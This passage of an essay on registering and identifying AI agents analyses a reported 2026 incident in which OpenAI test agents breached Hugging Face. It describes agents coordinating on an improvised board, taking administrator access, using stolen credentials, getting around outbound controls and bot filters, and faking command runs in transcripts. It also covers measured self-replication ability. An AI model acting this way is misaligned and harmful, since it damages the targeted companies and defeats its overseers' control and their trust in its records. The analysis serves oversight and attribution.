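Many unregistered copies will come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, put these models less than a year behind the best closed ones and point out that people can use and modify them without the developer's oversight. The developer can't register these copies because it doesn't know they exist. An identifier built into the weights might not last, since people can retrain a model they have downloaded. For example, further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo training that makes a model forget harmful knowledge. Most private copies are probably harmless, and their owners may just want to keep their data on their own computers.

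Careless deployment also produces unregistered copies. An operator forks a sandbox without telling the registry, or leaves a test agent running after the employee in charge has left. This is the easiest case to fix, because the platform that starts the copy can register it automatically.

Other operators evade registration on purpose. They can delete an agent's name and keys, reload it from its files and run it under a borrowed account. Automatic registration doesn't stop them, because they will choose a platform without it.

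Finally, an AI might copy itself without anyone's permission. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well models perform the individual tasks involved in copying themselves. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% within two years. The institute cautions that these results don't show that a model could replicate itself under real conditions.

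A calculation shows why the caveat matters. If replication took five tasks in a row and a model had a 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. A hundred independent attempts at those odds would almost certainly include a success, but copies of one model are not independent and may all fail at the same step.

Reid and colleagues include agent populations that replicate, or take over shared infrastructure, among the failures they examine.

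### How investigators told 1,200 agents apart

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a good test of attribution because the conditions were unusually favourable. A single company had started all the agents, kept records of their work and let outside investigators in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, could establish in six days at OpenAI.

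OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board inside an internal software store, and about 700 joined the attack. Knowing which model an agent ran on would not have narrowed the search much, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased research model and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

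The agents had to tell each other apart too, so they invented names. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task joined the board and chose a different ending to avoid confusion. Agents on another shared task apparently used the task's number followed by B, E or F. These names worked as instance identifiers, but the board didn't check them, so any agent could post under any name.

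Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name always belonged to one agent, so they matched messages with transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts and could find the writer of only three messages in a sample of 15 about the attack. On their third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and a better search method. In a new sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind another six. They concluded that a name usually referred to one agent, with occasional mix-ups.

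AI agents did most of this searching, and the investigation used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The researchers caught some of these agents making mistakes and expect they missed others.

The transcripts had several weaknesses as evidence:

- They gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock.
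- When an agent's machine was reset, its recent activity disappeared from the transcript and its memory returned to an earlier state. One agent then found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember, much like a restored purchasing agent that has forgotten a payment.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands that the agent had only appeared to run. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to detect.

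The board itself was also uncertain evidence, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it by the time OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had significantly altered the messages, but can't rule it out.

On 13 July one of the agents reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action. Some agents then published public keys and began signing their messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key, but nothing tied a key to a particular agent in OpenAI's records. *The Agent Record* would class such evidence as "unanchored". At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

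### Nine days from the attack to its source

Sorting out the individual agents took until August. Finding out whose agents they were took less time, but longer than one might expect given that OpenAI had all the transcripts. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
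| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data was affected |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, and the alert two days later did not point to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection because files the agents had left in an outside storage account included Hugging Face credentials. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

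Each company had part of the evidence, and a routine request brought the parts together. The search could have taken much longer if the agents had not left the credentials in that account, and it would have been harder if the operator had been a fraudster unwilling to cooperate.

Faster attribution might not have prevented the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test and found that agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call said there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

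### What better records would have changed

If OpenAI had given each agent its own key, held by a program outside the agent's machine, and the internal store had accepted only requests signed with these keys, each of the more than 70,000 messages and files on the board would have carried the name of the agent that posted it. No agent could have posted under another's name by accident, and the investigators could have skipped most of the work of matching posts to agents. The investigators would still have needed the transcripts to learn why the agents acted as they did.

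Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to the store with one shared credential, so nobody could tell from a login which agent had made it.

Identifiers would have helped Hugging Face much less. The agents used real Hugging Face users' credentials and worked partly through other people's machines. Hugging Face could have traced the requests only if OpenAI's systems had added an identifier to them as they left, but the agents had found ways around OpenAI's outbound controls.

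An append-only log outside the agents' reach could have recorded the time of every request to a shared service, kept those records through resets, and shown when a transcript didn't match the requests the agent had sent. OpenAI could then have searched for traffic to Hugging Face on 16 July and might have found the connection within hours. The log would have had to cover every service the agents could reach, including the internal store, which nobody had intended as a way out.

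On 19 July, agents on a different model gained administrator access with a signing key that earlier agents had left in shared storage. Lineage records would not have explained how the later agents got the key, because they were not copies of the earlier ones and there was no fork to record.

### Refusing service to unregistered agents

The company that started the July agents at least knew about them. When nobody but its owner knows a copy exists, registration can be enforced only if other firms turn away agents without a credential.

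Suppose a former employee takes the purchasing agent's files, including its memory and old key. He runs the copy on an open-weight model and wants it to order parts on the company's account so he can sell them. The copy has no birth record. Assume that computing firms, banks, websites and suppliers all require one.

A man with a credit card can rent a machine and run an agent on it without the computing firm knowing. The firm could detect the agent only by inspecting its customers' work, and honest customers with confidential data would object to that. Even if the firm did inspect, the man could run a smaller model on a computer at home.

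The copy tries to pay from the company's account. The bank asks for a current permit and, if the company has withdrawn the old key, refuses the payment. The former employee can still let the copy use his own card. That payment goes through, but the bank knows whose card it is, so investigators have a link to a responsible human unless the card was stolen.

Websites are a weak barrier because they must first work out which visitors are agents, and a copy can use an ordinary browser and pass as its owner. In July, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server, and the agents looked for another route. A website could close this gap only by asking human visitors for proof as well.

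The supplier is the hardest to fool. It won't deliver on credit without a chain of tokens that ends with the company's signature, and the copy doesn't have one. It would probably accept an order paid in advance with the man's own card, but then he would have bought the parts honestly.

None of these checks stops the copy from emailing a competitor the supplier's confidential price list, which the copy still has in memory. Refusing service works best against harm that requires someone else's money or trust.

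Other unregistered copies would fare differently:

| Who asks for a credential | A copy its company forgot to register | A copy run by organised criminals | An AI that copied itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing firm | Gets through on the company's account | Gets through under a false company name | Needs a stolen account or machine |
| Bank | Can't pay until registered | Gets through on borrowed accounts | Needs stolen money or a human helper |
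| Website | Can't enter if it admits to being an agent | Gets through as a person | Gets through as a person |
| Supplier | Gets no credit until registered | Gets through by paying in advance | Gets through if it can pay |

This system hinders organised criminals least, since they already know how to obtain accounts in other names. An AI that has copied itself has more difficulty because it has no legal identity of its own to show a bank or a computing firm. The system would also catch many careless operators, who would probably register once their agents stopped working.

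### Voluntary or compulsory registration

There seems to be no reliable count of how many deployed agents identify themselves. An agent that works in its user's browser, under the user's login, looks like the user to a website, so the website can't count agents that don't identify themselves. The available figures are small and indirect. *The Agent Record*'s registry serves more than 600 agents, while OpenAI started tens of thousands for one set of tests.

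Agents on the July message board had good reason to want to identify one another, but few signed their messages. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 of about 1,200 agents (under 2%) had published a key, and they had signed 429 of roughly 63,000 messages (under 1%). Signing began only that morning, when most of the agents had already stopped, so these shares understate how many would have signed if the scheme had existed from the start. Still, the agents had coordinated for days without it.

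Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will be insufficient and that the law will have to require registration. The incentives support their argument. Suppose registration gets an honest agent better credit terms worth $50 a month. For a fraudster who expects to make $600 from a false order, registration would also raise the chance of a $2,000 penalty from 10% to 90%. That would add $1,600 to his expected penalty, which is more than any realistic discount on credit would save him.

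But as the marketplace example shows, a voluntary register can work without the fraudster if enough honest agents join that others can refuse the rest without losing much business. HTTPS spread this way. Registration might spread more slowly, because an online shop that refuses unregistered agents loses their orders immediately, while much of the benefit goes to other shops. A legal duty would keep any one shop from losing customers to less careful competitors.

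The cost of compulsory registration depends on what people have to register. If registering each copy cost $1, a company that made 100 forks for a ten-minute job would pay $100, possibly more than the job was worth. Registering the agents in a 20,000-agent test would cost $20,000. It would be cheaper to register each operator once and let it issue names to its own copies. The registry would then rely on the operator to name every copy, though gaps in the fork numbers could reveal some omissions.

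Compulsory registration could also exclude small developers. A large platform can build registration into its product, while a student with an open-weight model would have to set up keys, prove their identity and keep records. The law could exempt agents that spend less than, for example, $100 a month, but 100 exempt copies could together spend nearly $10,000. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to each operator. Enforcing it would require someone to know who operates which agents, which is information the exemption was supposed to let small developers keep private.

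A legal duty would also make it harder to avoid the tracking that comes with lasting identifiers, because people could no longer choose an agent without one. If websites had to exclude unregistered agents, they would probably ask everyone to prove they are human, including people who have never used an agent. Personhood credentials would make this less intrusive, but a person without one could lose access to much of the web.

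The objection that worries me-too schemes least and governments most concerns whoever runs the registry.

If banks, computing firms and websites all refuse unlisted agents, deleting one entry can shut down a business within minutes. A government could use this power against its critics, and a company running the registry could use it against competitors. Competing registries would spread the power, but operators would then choose the least strict one. A better safeguard is to publish every removal in a witnessed log and, except in emergencies, let the operator appeal before the removal takes effect.

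Whoever holds the records also influences what others can find out. OpenAI set the dates that the July investigation covered, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They praise its cooperation, but they could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

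A limited duty to register seems easier to justify than a universal one. The law could require registration for agents that buy on credit, handle other people's money or rent large amounts of computing power, since the firms they deal with already have reason to check who they are. A student's agent that only reads public web pages could stay unregistered.
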